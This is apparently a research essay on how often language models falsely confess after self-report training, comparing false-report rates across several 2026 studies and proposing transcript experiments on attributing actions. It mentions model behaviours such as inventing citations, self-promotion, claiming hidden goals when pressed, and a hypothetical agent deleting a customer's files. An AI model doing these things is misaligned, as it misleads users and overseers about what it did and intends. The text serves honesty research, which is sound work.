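A model can confess falsely in at least three ways. It may report a fault that isn't in the transcript, report a real fault as its own when someone else wrote it, or describe an honest mistake as a lie. Published error rates mostly cover the first kind.

Li and colleagues' false-report rate of 0–1% is the clearest figure after self-report training. It comes from runs in which the system prompt contained no secret objective. When the prompt did contain one, an admission counted as correct even if the model hadn't achieved the objective, and success rates ranged from 45% to 100%. The 0–1% rate therefore measures false reports about instructions, not about actions.

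Chaurasia and colleagues' score of 48 points is the rate of true admissions minus the rate of false ones, so very different models could get it. A model that admits 50% of the errors and falsely retracts 2% of the correct answers would score the same as one that admits 90% and retracts 42%. In OpenAI's tests, confessions to some misbehaviours became slightly more common after training even in runs where the misbehaviour hadn't occurred. Either greater thoroughness or a growing readiness to say "yes" could explain this increase.

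Any confession rate measured after training also needs a baseline, because models differ widely before training. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models 40 questions about each of four unwanted traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions, and two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) checked whether training on another model's text creates false confessions by itself. They trained the same Llama model on ordinary chat answers from a harmless teacher, then pressed it to name its hidden goal. For 12 of 14 traits, it confessed at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, forming emotional bonds with users and promoting itself, the rate reached 16.5%.

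Prasanna and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the prompt. When pressed for a goal, the model tends to invent one about keeping users engaged or advertising its developer, and it did this before training too, at rates of 9% and 6.5%. Training may have raised the rate, but the 16.5% figure is the highest among 35 checkpoints, so it exaggerates the increase. Their training data contained no confessions, so the result is a baseline for training on supplied text in general, not a measure of what self-report training does.

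There is very little direct evidence about false claims of authorship. In the apoptosis dialogue, the model is trained to call a supplied answer "my previous response". Many of the replies in Li and colleagues' training data use similar wording, although others, such as "No, that information was not accurate", don't attribute the answer to anyone. After training, their model confessed when shown GPT-4.1's transcripts almost as readily as when shown its own. But nobody asked it who had written the transcripts, and the untrained model might have claimed them too. The experiment therefore can't show whether training taught the model to claim actions it hadn't taken.

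A direct test would use three sets of agent transcripts about the same harmful action, such as deleting a customer's files. In the first set, the model deleted the files itself. In the second, someone inserted the deletion into the model's turn. In the third, the files were never deleted, but the user accuses the model of deleting them. Before and after self-report training, the researcher would ask the model whether the files were deleted, whether it deleted them and whether it meant to. Each question would need several wordings, because Nguyen and colleagues' models learned to disown openings supplied to them when asked one question but not when asked another.

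An experiment could also vary the reply that models are trained to give. One group would learn to say "My previous response was false", and another would learn to say "That answer is false, but I didn't write it". If training on the second reply improved honesty just as broadly, developers could keep the benefit of supplied mistakes without training the model to say it made them.
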